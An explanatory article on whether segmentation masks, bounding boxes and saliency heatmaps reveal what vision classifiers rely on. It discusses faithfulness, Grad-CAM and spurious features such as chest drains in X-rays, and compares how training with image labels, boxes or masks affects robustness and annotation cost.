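# Does pixel-level localisation show what a vision model relies on?

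## What masks, boxes and heatmaps claim to show

A vision model computes an output from the pixel values of an image. A classifier computes a score for each label on a list, for instance "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) and "no pneumothorax". Other models mark where something is in an image, which is called localisation. A segmentation model produces a mask, which labels every pixel as belonging or not belonging to a given object or finding. A detector produces a bounding box, a rectangle around the object that usually includes some background. A classifier doesn't mark a location, so researchers have devised methods that compute a heatmap for it afterwards, giving each pixel or region a score for its importance to the classifier's output. Heatmaps are also called saliency maps or attribution maps.

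A marked region does not by itself establish why a model made its decision, though people often read it that way. When a heatmap highlights the collapsed part of a lung, for example, a reader may conclude that the classifier recognised the collapse. It may have, but it could also have reached the correct answer from something else in the image.

In a well-documented case, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the classifier's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.94 for pneumothorax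 with a drain and 0.77 without. The overall figure of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the positive test cases had a drain. Patients without a drain are the untreated ones, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) also found higher confidence in pneumothorax whenever a drain was present, in both sexes and whether or not the patient had the condition, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still used the drain as a test case.

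The drain is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the label describes. Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, add that such features do not generalise, so a model that uses them can do well on one hospital's data and badly elsewhere.

### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

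A model relies on a part or property of an image to the extent that changing it changes the model's output. An experimenter can test this without drawing a heatmap, because reliance is a fact about the model, while faithfulness and plausibility are properties of explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language models, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The same terms apply equally well to images, where a faithful explanation accurately shows what the model relies on.

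Jacovi and Goldberg argue for keeping the two apart by imagining a system that explains its answers by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because the sensible-looking highlights coincide with the right answers, yet none of the highlights has anything to do with how the model reached its answer. A useful and convincing explanation can therefore be wholly unfaithful. They suggest that this may be the worst case when, say, a judge believes the explanation that comes with a prediction of reoffending.

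From this they draw the rule that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation nor labels that people have provided. If people already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, and what they think the model ought to use is no evidence of what it does use. For images, the rule excludes the most natural check, which is to score how well the heatmap overlaps with the region an expert would outline. Overlap scores are informative about localisation, but if a classifier relies on the drain, a faithful heatmap will highlight the drain and overlap poorly with the expert's outline.

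A clear gain in a heatmap's overlap with the target need not bring a clear gain in its faithfulness to what the model relies on. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier with and without an added loss that rewards heatmaps for moving along with the image when it is flipped or cropped. With the added loss, the share of images whose highest-scoring heatmap pixel lay inside the tumour rose from 27.24% to 36.02%. They also ran three faithfulness tests, which remove or restore pixels and record the model's output. The score improved on one test, got worse on another and stayed level on the third. These shifts were small, and the study used one dataset and one random seed, so it does not establish that faithfulness fell.

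Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any heatmap simplifies the model it describes, so the two will diverge on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think the search for strictly faithful explanations is hopeless. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines the ideal for images as an explanation that marks all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A heatmap can fall short of this by missing a region that influenced the output, such as the drain, or by marking one that made no difference, such as a rib.

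### Four outputs that look alike

A coloured patch over a lung may have been made in any of four ways, and how it was made determines what it implies about the model's reliance on that area.

A mask produced by a segmentation model marks where the lesion is, and comparing it with an expert's outline measures its accuracy. The mask isn't meant to show which pixels a model relied on. A classifier running beside the segmentation model may use quite different pixels, and even the segmentation model may use pixels outside the outline to place it.

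A mask is more closely connected to a decision if a later step computes the decision from it. The simplest such step is a fixed rule. In one of its datasets, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* counts an X-ray as positive for pneumothorax if the annotated mask contains any pixels. If the same rule is applied to a predicted mask, the diagnosis can depend on the image only through the mask. The mask then fully explains the last step, but not why the segmentation model drew it. The connection is looser in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), where a segmentation model outlines the lungs, image processing widens the outline to include neighbouring structures, and a classifier receives the masked X-ray. This mask limits which pixels the classifier can use, but doesn't show which ones it used. A drain lying across the lung would still be inside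 the mask, so the classifier could rely on it.

The patch may instead be a heatmap produced for a classifier after it has made its prediction. This is the only one of the four meant solely to show what the model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg describe heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input matter more than others to the decision. But the classifier does not use the heatmap, so deleting or replacing it would not change the prediction. A heatmap can therefore be wrong about the classifier without any visible sign of the error.

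A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and replies in text, can produce a box or mask as evidence for its answer. The model generates this box or mask as another output, so the marked region may have played no part in producing the answer, though readers will naturally assume it did. *AnswerMap* (2026), a method that derives a map from a vision-language model's own answers, acknowledges that such a map could be confabulation. It proposes removing the marked region, asking the question again, and comparing how often the answer changes with how often it changes after a random region of equal size is removed.

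People also supply masks and boxes as annotations for training and testing models. For a pneumothorax, an image-level label records only that it is present somewhere in the image, a box narrows it down to a rectangle, and a mask marks its exact pixels. Saab and colleagues use the term "spatial specificity" for how much information an annotation gives about location. A reference region is an annotated area used to score a heatmap or a predicted mask. More specific annotations give a model more information about where the finding is, but a model trained on masks may still rely on pixels outside them.

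### How a heatmap is made

The most direct method is the occlusion map, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It covers a small square of the image with grey, runs the classifier again and records how far the score for the chosen class drops. It repeats this step by step across the whole image, and the drops, plotted at the square's positions, form the heatmap. In one example, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and with the face hidden but the ball in view, the classifier's top label became "tennis ball". In another, the strongest feature inside the network responded to the lettering on a car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel, which shows that strong activity inside a network does not prove that the output depends on it.

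An occlusion map has the advantage of measuring reliance by experiment. However, it requires running the classifier again for every position of the square, and the grey square adds something new to the image. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixel values instead, which may produce a different map.

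Gradient times input replaces the experiment with an estimate. The gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to a pixel $x_p$ is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes slightly. Multiplying it by the pixel's value gives

$$x_p\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_p} \;\approx\; y^c(\text{image}) - y^c(\text{image with } x_p = 0),$$

which, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just A Black Box*, is a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the pixel were set to zero. One backward pass through the network yields the estimate for every pixel at once. The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line all the way to zero, and networks do not oblige. Shrikumar and colleagues give a tiny network with two inputs, both at −1, and an output of 0.1. Setting both inputs to zero raises the output to 0.5, so the inputs plainly matter.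 Yet both gradients are zero, because a unit between input and output has switched off and stays off under small changes. Gradient times input therefore gives both inputs a score of zero.

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works on what the network has computed just before its decision. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of small grids, known as feature maps, and each grid records where in the image some visual pattern occurs. In the networks for which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) designed CAM, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, the last step sums each feature map $A^k$ over all its cells, multiplies the sum by a learned weight $w_k^c$ for class $c$, and adds up the results. Changing the order of addition gives the same score as a sum over places:

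$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

The heatmap is the grid $M^c$ stretched to the size of the image. The grid's cells add up exactly to the class score, leaving aside a constant term, so CAM fully accounts for how the feature maps contribute to the score. The step from cells to pixels is less exact, because the activation in one cell can depend on a patch of the image much wider than the area the stretched cell covers.

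CAM also attracted attention for localisation. A 2015 network trained only on image-level labels, with thresholds used to turn its heatmaps into boxes, made errors on 37.1% of images in a standard localisation test, close to the 34.2% for an older network trained with full supervision. This shows that the heatmaps tended to fall on the right object.

CAM requires a network that ends in this pooled sum. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the requirement by estimating the weights from gradients:

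1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Pick a class $c$ and compute the gradient of its raw score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Add up the maps with these weights, set negative values to zero, and stretch the result to the size of the image.

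In symbols,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

where ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. It keeps only evidence in favour of the class. On the networks for which CAM was designed, Grad-CAM gives the CAM map up to scale, apart from the negative values. Elsewhere it is an approximation, and the averaging in step 3 discards the information about where in a feature map the score was sensitive, which can lead Grad-CAM to mark places the score does not depend on. The map is also coarse. For the networks of 2016 it had 14 by 14 cells, so on an image of 224 by 224 pixels one cell stands for a block of 256 pixels. In exchange, Grad-CAM needs one forward and one partial backward pass, and on the cat-and-dog photograph that Selvaraju and colleagues use as an illustration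 it came out very similar to the far more expensive occlusion map.

All of these methods spread importance over pixels that are in the image, so even with refined formulas they cannot mark a feature that is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch that researchers had added to training images. The model then labelled a sheep without the patch as a cow, and Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause because the patch was not in the image. The same limit applies to the missed pneumothorax cases. If the classifier missed them because the X-rays showed no drain, a heatmap cannot reveal that.

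### "Why this class?" and "why this class rather than that one?"

Even with a perfect method, the user must choose which number to explain. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?" and points out that most heatmap methods address only the first. The answer also depends on how broad the categories are. Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the label was "dog" and not "cat".

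The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, for example, are both birds with blue bodies, but their wings differ. Suppose that in a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, the body adds 3 points to the raw scores of both species, and the wings add 1 point to the Blue Grosbeak score only. A correct heatmap for the Blue Grosbeak score would put three quarters of its weight on the body, while a correct heatmap for the lead over Grandala would put all of its weight on the wings, because the body's 3 points cancel.

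The bird example comes from *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which adapts Grad-CAM to compare similar classes. It replaces the score $y^c$ with $y^c - \gamma y^d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it counts. Because gradients are linear, each weight becomes $\alpha_k^c - \gamma\alpha_k^d$, and feature maps that favour both species lose influence. To test whether the new maps find the distinguishing details, Zhang and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more confidence fell for the target class than for its closest rival. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this difference rose as expected, though modestly, from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM.

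Users can switch between the questions without noticing. Classifiers usually convert their raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1, using a function called softmax. Shrikumar and colleagues show that evidence contributing equally to every class's raw score has no effect on these probabilities. A heatmap of the probability therefore compares the class with the others, whereas a heatmap of the raw score does not. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) confirm this difference in their *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*. If a caption reads only "Grad-CAM, Blue Grosbeak", the reader can't tell whether the heatmap is of the probability or the raw score.

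Some maps seem to answer neither question. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues showed a building for which the "dome" map marked the round top and the "palace" map marked the flat part below. *CASE* (2025) tested more broadly whether maps differ by label, comparing the highest-scoring parts of maps for different labels on the same image across five CAM-type methods, four network designs and two datasets. Most of the methods failed to distinguish competing classes, including some with quite different meanings. Near-identical maps could accurately reflect shared evidence for two kinds of blue bird, but that explanation is much weaker for classes that have little in common.

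### The lesion and the tube

A small artificial case lets us compare explanations with a known truth. In an image of 100 pixels, a lesion occupies 10, a tube occupies 5 and the remaining 85 are background. A classifier adds 0.2 to the image's score if the lesion is visible and 0.8 if the tube is visible. With both visible, the score is 1.0. Covering the whole lesion lowers it to 0.8, and covering the whole tube instead lowers it to 0.2. The classifier relies on both, but four times as much on the tube. There is only one score, so there is no rival class to choose, and the two contributions add. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this kind of independence between parts as the assumption behind treating heatmaps as explanations. Real networks seldom satisfy it, so this is an easy case for a heatmap.

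A separate segmentation model could outline the lesion perfectly, with all 10 lesion pixels inside the mask and no others, but the mask would provide no information about the classifier. If the classifier's weights were swapped, so that the lesion counted for 0.8 and the tube for 0.2, the mask would not change.

Two heatmaps for the original classifier divide their total score as follows, evenly within each region.

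| Region | Pixels | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 10 | 90% (9% per pixel) | 20% (2% per pixel) |
| Tube | 5 | 10% (2% per pixel) | 80% (16% per pixel) |
| Background | 85 | 0% | 0% |

A radiologist who saw the two maps without knowing the rule would probably judge A more plausible, because it highlights what a doctor would look for.

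## Choosing image labels, boxes or masks for training

The example of the lesion and the tube took the classifier's weights as given, but the kind of annotation used in training affects how much weight a tube gets. Suppose most training X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a chest tube. If the X-rays have only image labels, a network that responds to tubes gets most of the labels right, so training penalises it only lightly. If they have masks, the same network makes an error at every tube pixel outside the collapsed area, because the annotator marked those pixels as background.

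Image labels can leave open which parts of an image a model relies on. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) hid the clinically relevant part of chest X-rays and eye photographs from image classifiers. Models trained on full images still performed well, and they did better without that part than with only that part.

A model trained on masks may still rely on pixels outside them, so only testing it on new images can show whether the masks had the intended effect. The usual measure for this is robust AUROC, which is AUROC on cases where the spurious feature no longer goes with the label. For pneumothorax, these are X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax and X-rays with a pneumothorax but no tube. A robust AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the model tends to score the X-rays with only a tube above those with only a pneumothorax.

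### Why pixel labels should help

Saab and colleagues formalised this intuition in 2022. In their data model of an $n \times n$ image, $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if pixel $(i,j)$ is abnormal, $S_{ij}$ is 1 if it belongs to the spurious feature, and $\tilde Y_{ij}$ is the label the network receives in training. The received label adds a margin to the true mask, so a pixel counts as positive if some abnormal pixel lies less than $\lfloor n/r \rfloor$ pixels away, both horizontally and vertically. At $r = 1$ the margin spans the whole image, which amounts to an image label. At $r = n$ there is no margin, and $\tilde Y = Y$, the exact mask. Boxes fall somewhere between the two.

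They also built a toy dataset based on this model. Each image has 40 by 40 pixels of random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Abnormal images contain an 8 by 8 square that is slightly brighter than the background (mean 2). The spurious feature is a much darker 12 by 12 square (mean −10). Among the 150 training images, it appears in every abnormal image and no normal one, but it appears in half of the test images of each kind.

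Their variance measure, $\mathrm{Var}(X_{ij} \mid \tilde Y_{ij} = 1)$, is the spread of brightness among the pixels with a positive label. Let $\gamma$ be the share of those pixels that are really abnormal and $q$ the share that belong to the dark square. The measure then works out as

$$\sigma^2 + \mu_a^2\,\gamma(1-\gamma) + \mu_s^2\,q(1-q) - 2\mu_a\mu_s\,\gamma q,$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise and $\mu_a$ and $\mu_s$ are the mean brightness of the abnormal and the dark square. With an image label, all 1,600 pixels are positive, so $\gamma = 64/1600 = 0.04$ and $q = 144/1600 = 0.09$. The variance comes to about 9.5, of which the dark square alone accounts for 8.2. With an exact mask, $\gamma = 1$ and $q = 0$, and only the noise variance of 1 remains. Saab and colleagues argue that a network trained on more uniform positive pixels will form a tighter internal cluster for the class, and they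 cite earlier theory that links tight clusters to robustness.

The other measure is the mutual information $I(S_{ij}; Y_{ij} \mid \tilde Y_{ij} = 1)$. Among pixels with a positive label, it gives the amount by which knowing whether a pixel is spurious reduces the uncertainty about whether it is abnormal. It simplifies to

$$H(q) - (1-\gamma)\,H(w), \qquad q = w(1-\gamma),$$

where $w$ is the chance that a pixel outside the abnormal area is spurious and $H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability $p$. As the labels approach the true mask, $\gamma$ approaches 1 and both terms go to zero. At that point every positive pixel is abnormal, so there is no uncertainty left for the spurious feature to reduce.

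As the share of positive pixels that are abnormal increases, the mutual information can rise before it falls to zero. With the toy dataset's values, the formula gives 0.006 bits for image labels and peaks at 0.05 bits when the share is about 63%. Saab and colleagues allow for this rise, since they prove a decrease only from 64% upwards. The mutual information argument therefore supports using exact masks, but it gives no general reason to expect a loose box to beat an image label.

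One assumption behind the algebra is that a background pixel is equally likely to be spurious whether or not the coarse label covers it. This is doubtful for chest tubes, because doctors insert them into the pneumothorax, so a box around the pneumothorax will contain more of the tube than a box elsewhere.

The more important assumption is that the abnormal and spurious regions never overlap. If they don't overlap, an exact mask labels every spurious pixel negative, so training penalises the network for responding to the spurious feature. If they do, as when hair lies across a mole, the hair pixels inside the outline are labelled positive. The mutual information is still zero, because every pixel inside the mask is abnormal by definition. Zero mutual information therefore does not prove that the trained network ignores the spurious feature.

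In the toy experiment, where the assumptions hold, robust AUROC rose as the labels became more specific. The similarity between the network's representations of normal images with and without the dark square also rose, from 0.13 with image labels to 0.89 with masks, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

### Chest tubes

Saab and colleagues then trained networks on SIIM-ACR, a public set of 12,047 chest X-rays, of which 2,669 show a pneumothorax and have an expert's mask. They also trained networks to recognise melanoma in 2,594 close-up photographs of skin lesions from ISIC, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. For the skin images they used an existing split that strengthens the label's correlation with seven spurious features in the training set and reverses it in the test set, so overall and robust AUROC are the same for this dataset.

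| Annotation and method | X-rays, overall AUROC | X-rays, robust AUROC | Skin lesions, robust AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels, ordinary training | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.359 |
| Image labels, JTT | 0.926 | 0.559 | 0.444 |
| Image labels, GEORGE | 0.920 | 0.634 | 0.514 |
| Boxes, ordinary training | 0.924 | 0.720 | 0.305 |
| Masks, ordinary training | 0.933 | 0.820 | 0.727 |

JTT and GEORGE are training methods that use only image labels. They use a preliminary model's errors (JTT) or clusters in its internal features (GEORGE) to find likely hidden subgroups, such as patients without a tube, and then correct for them. Both methods helped, but less than boxes did on the X-rays and much less than masks did on either dataset.

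On the X-rays, training with masks instead of image labels raised overall AUROC by 0.024 and robust AUROC by 0.365. A hospital that compared the models only on ordinary test data would see little reason to pay for masks.

Some of the increase from 0.455 with image labels to 0.720 with boxes may come from differences between the models rather than the annotations. The image-label model is a standard classification network, whereas the box and mask models are segmentation networks that also trained on randomly distorted copies of the images. The difference between the box and mask results is easier to attribute to the annotations, because those two models differ only in whether the positive pixels fill a rectangle or follow the outline.

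Training with masks didn't close the gap between robust and overall performance, and reliance on tubes is only one possible reason. A segmentation network can still use a tube, because its tip can lie inside the pneumothorax and the rest of it indicates where in the chest to look. But patients with a tube may have had larger collapses, which are easier to find, so even a model that ignored tubes could score lower on the robust cases.

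In *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation* (2023), Hooper, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on a different dataset, CANDID, which contains 19,237 chest X-rays. Robust AUROC was 0.84 for a model trained on masks and 0.58 for a classifier trained on image labels. Several of the researchers also worked on the 2022 study, so this is a replication on new data but not by an independent group.

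### Hair, rulers and gel bubbles

Unlike the X-ray masks, the ISIC skin masks can outline something harmless, because a benign mole is also a lesion. Saab and colleagues define an image as positive if any pixel is abnormal, but they don't explain how they get from "lesion" to "melanoma". For their definition to work, benign lesions must count as background, with empty masks, and only melanomas can keep their outlines. Hooper and colleagues, who also use masks to classify melanoma, state their rule in full: an image is positive if at least 100 pixels have a predicted probability of 0.5 or more.

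A mask marks where a melanoma is, but the network still has to learn what distinguishes a melanoma from a mole, and it can use anything inside the outline to do so. Saab and colleagues checked which spurious features still affected the mask-trained model by comparing its performance on test images with and without each one. The performance gaps were largest for the features that overlap the lesion most often. Hair always overlapped it, gel bubbles did in about half of the images that contained them, and rulers did in about a fifth. Dark corners rarely touch the lesion, and they made the least difference.

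Overlap may also explain why boxes failed. The boxes covered roughly 50% more of the image than the masks, and all seven spurious features overlapped the boxes far more than the masks. On the X-rays, boxes cut the variance measure from 0.99 to 0.47, close to the 0.42 for masks. On the skin images, they cut it only from 1.28 to 1.14, against 0.88 for masks. Saab and colleagues suspect that overlap is the cause but did not test this, for instance by tightening the boxes. The box score of 0.305 had a large standard deviation between training runs (0.084), so it is safer to conclude that boxes brought no benefit than that they did harm.

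Mask training can teach a network where objects are, but the background may still affect how it labels them. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, trained segmentation networks to outline birds and label them as landbirds or waterbirds. When the background matched the type of bird in 95% of training images rather than 50%, the share of bird pixels that one network gave the wrong type rose from 5.7% to 12.6%. The share it missed altogether rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%.

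### Signals that have no location

Some spurious signals affect the whole image, so a mask cannot exclude them. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) used breast MRI scans from more than 900 cancer patients, some from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and some from 3-tesla scanners. The task was to decide whether a single slice contains a tumour. For the training and validation sets, they chose patients so that the tumour slices came from 1.5-tesla scanners and the tumour-free slices from 3-tesla scanners. The test set did not have this link between field strength and tumour.

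Two networks of different designs, trained on MRI slices whose labels correlated with the scanner's field strength, reached a validation accuracy of 0.99 but scored 0.52 and 0.55 on the test set. Networks trained on ordinary random splits scored around 0.8. The two networks labelled 1.5-tesla slices as tumours and 3-tesla slices as healthy, although people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart by eye. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same result. Correlating the label with whether the slice was upside down had a similar effect, with an accuracy of 1.00 in validation and 0.52 in the test. Correlating it with patients' ethnicity or menopausal status lowered test accuracy less, to about 0.7.

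Won and colleagues trained on slice labels only, so their experiment doesn't show what masks would have done. With masks, most pixels in a tumour slice would carry both the scanner's signature and a background label, so a network could no longer locate the tumour from the signature alone. But it could still avoid any training error by outlining suspicious tissue in 1.5-tesla slices and nothing in 3-tesla slices. Saab and colleagues likewise say that shifts spread evenly across the image are hard to overcome with spatial labels.

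Position is a milder case, and masks did help with it. In the CANDID X-rays, the image-label classifier of Hooper and colleagues found 92% of the pneumothoraces in the lower right of the chest and 71% of those in the upper left. The model trained on masks found 94% in its best region and 87% in its worst. A segmentation network has to locate the pneumothorax in each training image, which may be why it depends less on where pneumothoraces usually occur.

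Some tasks have no distinct region to mask. In estimating bone age from an X-ray, for example, the whole image matters. Hooper and colleagues exclude such tasks and restrict their argument to findings that occupy part of the image and alone determine its label.

### Patch labels

Annotators can also divide a large image into tiles, or patches, and label each one. Saab and colleagues describe patch labels as more specific than image labels but less specific than masks, which suggests that patch labels should reduce reliance on spurious features. But cutting up an image changes what the training examples look like, which can create a correlation that the whole images didn't have.

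Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, describe such a case in microscope images of tumours. They labelled a patch positive if it contained at least one tumour pixel. Because tumours in these images are large and compact, positive patches tended to be full of tissue, while negative patches were mostly black background. The amount of tissue therefore predicted the label well, even though a lot of tissue is healthy.

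An ordinary classifier averaged 93.5% accuracy across the two classes, tumour and no tumour. Asaad and colleagues then split the test patches into four groups, by class and by whether they contained much or little tissue. Accuracy in the worst group was 63.75% when "little" meant tissue covered under 10% of the patch, and 48.94% when it meant under 3%. Tumour patches with little tissue include the edges of the tumour, where a surgeon has to decide how much to cut.

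Part of the problem could be fixed without new annotation. Selecting the version of the model with the best worst-group accuracy, rather than the best class-averaged accuracy, raised worst-group accuracy from 63.75% to 73.54%. A training method that counteracts the correlation raised it to 80.93% but lowered class-averaged accuracy from 93.5% to 90.9%. Asaad and colleagues did not train a segmentation model for comparison, so it is still unclear whether training on the masks from which they derived the patch labels would have avoided the problem.

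### What the annotation costs

Saab and colleagues estimated that once a clinician has found the abnormality, an image label takes one click, a box two, and a mask about 45. If each click takes one second and the clinician earns 100 dollars an hour, image labels for 10,000 positive images with one abnormality each would take 2.8 hours and cost about 280 dollars. Boxes would take twice as long and cost about 280 dollars more. Masks would take 125 hours and cost 12,500 dollars, about 12,200 more than image labels.

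The estimate leaves out the time spent finding the abnormality, so it overstates how much longer a mask takes than a label. Ciga and Martel (2019), in *Learning to segment images with classification labels*, report that a pathologist who annotated breast cancer images spent about 20% of the time identifying the cancer and 80% drawing its boundaries. By that measure a mask takes about five times as long as a label, rather than the 45 times estimated from clicks. The ratio matters because Hooper and colleagues found that models trained with masks on a tenth of the images outperformed classifiers trained with labels on all of them. Drawing masks on a tenth of the images would take half as long as labelling all of them at the pathologist's ratio, but four and a half times as long at the click ratio. Labels take even less time where a hospital can extract them from its existing records.

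The best type of annotation to buy also depends on the size of the dataset. When Saab and colleagues trained on 600 X-rays, half of them positive, boxes and masks gave almost the same robust AUROC, 0.654 and 0.656. At their prices, boxes for the 300 positive images add about $8 and masks about $370. With 2,200 images, masks scored 0.749 and boxes 0.715. With the full training set, masks rose to 0.820 but boxes only to 0.720. Adding a loss that pulls the network's representations of abnormal pixels together raised the mask score at 600 images to 0.697, but brought no gain at 2,200.

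Promptable segmentation models have since made masks cheaper. The best known, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) from 2023, generates a mask from a box or point that a user supplies. If the masks needed no correction, masking the 10,000 images would cost only as much as drawing boxes, plus computing time. If a clinician spent ten seconds checking each mask, that would add roughly 2,800 dollars, still less than a quarter of the 2022 estimate.

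Generated masks need correction, at least on difficult images. *Boxes2Pixels* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) used SAM to convert boxes into masks for about 13,000 drone photographs of wind turbine blades. SAM marked shadows, stains and surface texture as defects and missed thin cracks even when the box enclosed them. Standard segmentation networks trained on these masks reproduced the errors.

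Lendering and colleagues responded by letting the network's predictions override its training labels, but only from background to defect. If a generated mask marks a pixel as background but the network is more than 90% confident of a defect there, training treats the pixel as a defect. This raised the share of defect pixels that the network found from 62% to 81%, measured against hand-drawn test masks. Overlap with those masks improved by 0.097, while overlap with SAM's own masks improved by only 0.016. A team that saves money by generating its training masks therefore still needs some hand-drawn masks for testing.

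The experiment measured the quality of outlines, not reliance on spurious features, but the two are connected. When a generated mask includes a shadow, the shadow's pixels get the positive label, just like hair inside a melanoma's outline. If the extra area contains a spurious feature, the mask loses some of the advantage over a box that justified using it.

Generated masks can also be used to cut the object out of its surroundings before classification. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports large gains from this on images with misleading backgrounds, with accuracy reaching 100% on a benchmark of cars in urban and rural scenes and 78.5% on a harder set. The classifier can still use any spurious feature on the object itself, such as a drain inside a lung mask.

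Cutting out the object also assumes that the background is irrelevant. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) describes a task where existing methods improved markedly on unfamiliar data once the masks covered all the relevant regions. Even then, they beat ordinary training only with a larger training set. Experts also do not always agree on what belongs inside the outline. ISIC workshop slides describe 2,394 skin images with 5,111 masks by 15 annotators. The masks for 23 of these images conflict entirely, so those lesions have no agreed version of the exact mask that the theory assumes.

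## Connecting a predicted mask to the decision it is meant to explain

Even an accurate mask explains a decision only to the extent that the system computes the decision from it. Researchers can test this by editing the mask, leaving the image unchanged and recomputing the label. If erasing a pneumothorax from the mask cannot change the diagnosis, the diagnosis did not depend on the mask. They can also keep the mask fixed and change the image. If the label still changes, information from the image is reaching it without passing through the mask.

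### Four arrangements

Suppose a system receives a chest X-ray, outlines a pneumothorax and outputs the label "pneumothorax". Its designers could have connected the outline and the label in any of four ways.

| Arrangement | Effect on the label of editing the mask | What the mask explains |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule turns the mask into a label | Follows from the rule, and a person can work it out by hand | The whole step from mask to label |
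| A trained classifier receives only the mask | Possible change, but someone has to run the classifier to find out | That the label came from this mask, but not which part of it mattered |
| One network has separate outputs for mask and label | None | Nothing directly, though both outputs use shared internal features |
| A separate segmentation model runs beside the classifier | None | Nothing about the classifier |

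In a network that outputs both a mask and a label, training on masks can change the features the two outputs share, and so change what the label relies on. But the network does not compute the label for a given X-ray from the mask, so it could outline the collapsed lung correctly and still base its label on the chest tube.

*Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) segments the skin lesion and measures its asymmetry, border irregularity and colour variation. A separate network classifies the photograph, and the system aligns that network's features with the lesion measurements. Alignment should make the two agree more often, but editing the mask does not change the label as long as the classifier computes it from its own image features.

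*Segment Anything in Pathology Images with Natural Language* (2025) tries two designs on breast cancer images. One segments the objects in the tissue and then uses them to classify the image. The other trains a classifier first, then estimates how important each segmented object was to its prediction. In the second design the masks only supply the regions, so the explanation is as faithful as the importance estimate.

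Some designs fall between the four. *Segmentation-Assisted Fully Convolutional Neural Network Enhances Deep Learning Performance* describes a 2023 system for diabetic eye disease that overlays a map of probable new blood vessels on the original photograph and classifies the combination. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, the classifier receives the pixels inside a lung mask. Editing the mask can change the label in both systems, but so can changing the image while the mask stays the same. Passing the first test therefore doesn't show that the label depends only on the mask.

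### A rule with two thresholds

In their 2023 study, Hooper and colleagues used a fixed rule and included only tasks that met three conditions. The finding must be in the foreground and not fill the image. It must be present exactly when the label is positive, since otherwise an empty mask would not imply a negative label. The background should not inform the label. This condition concerns what a correct diagnosis may use, so pneumothorax qualifies even though tubes in the background correlate with it.

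The rule is the one described for melanoma, with a probability threshold of $t = 0.5$ for each pixel and at least $\tau = 100$ pixels past that threshold for a positive image. 100 pixels are about 0.01% of a 1,024 by 1,024 X-ray. The rule only counts pixels, so moving a patch of 500 positive pixels from the lung to a corner of the X-ray would not change the label.

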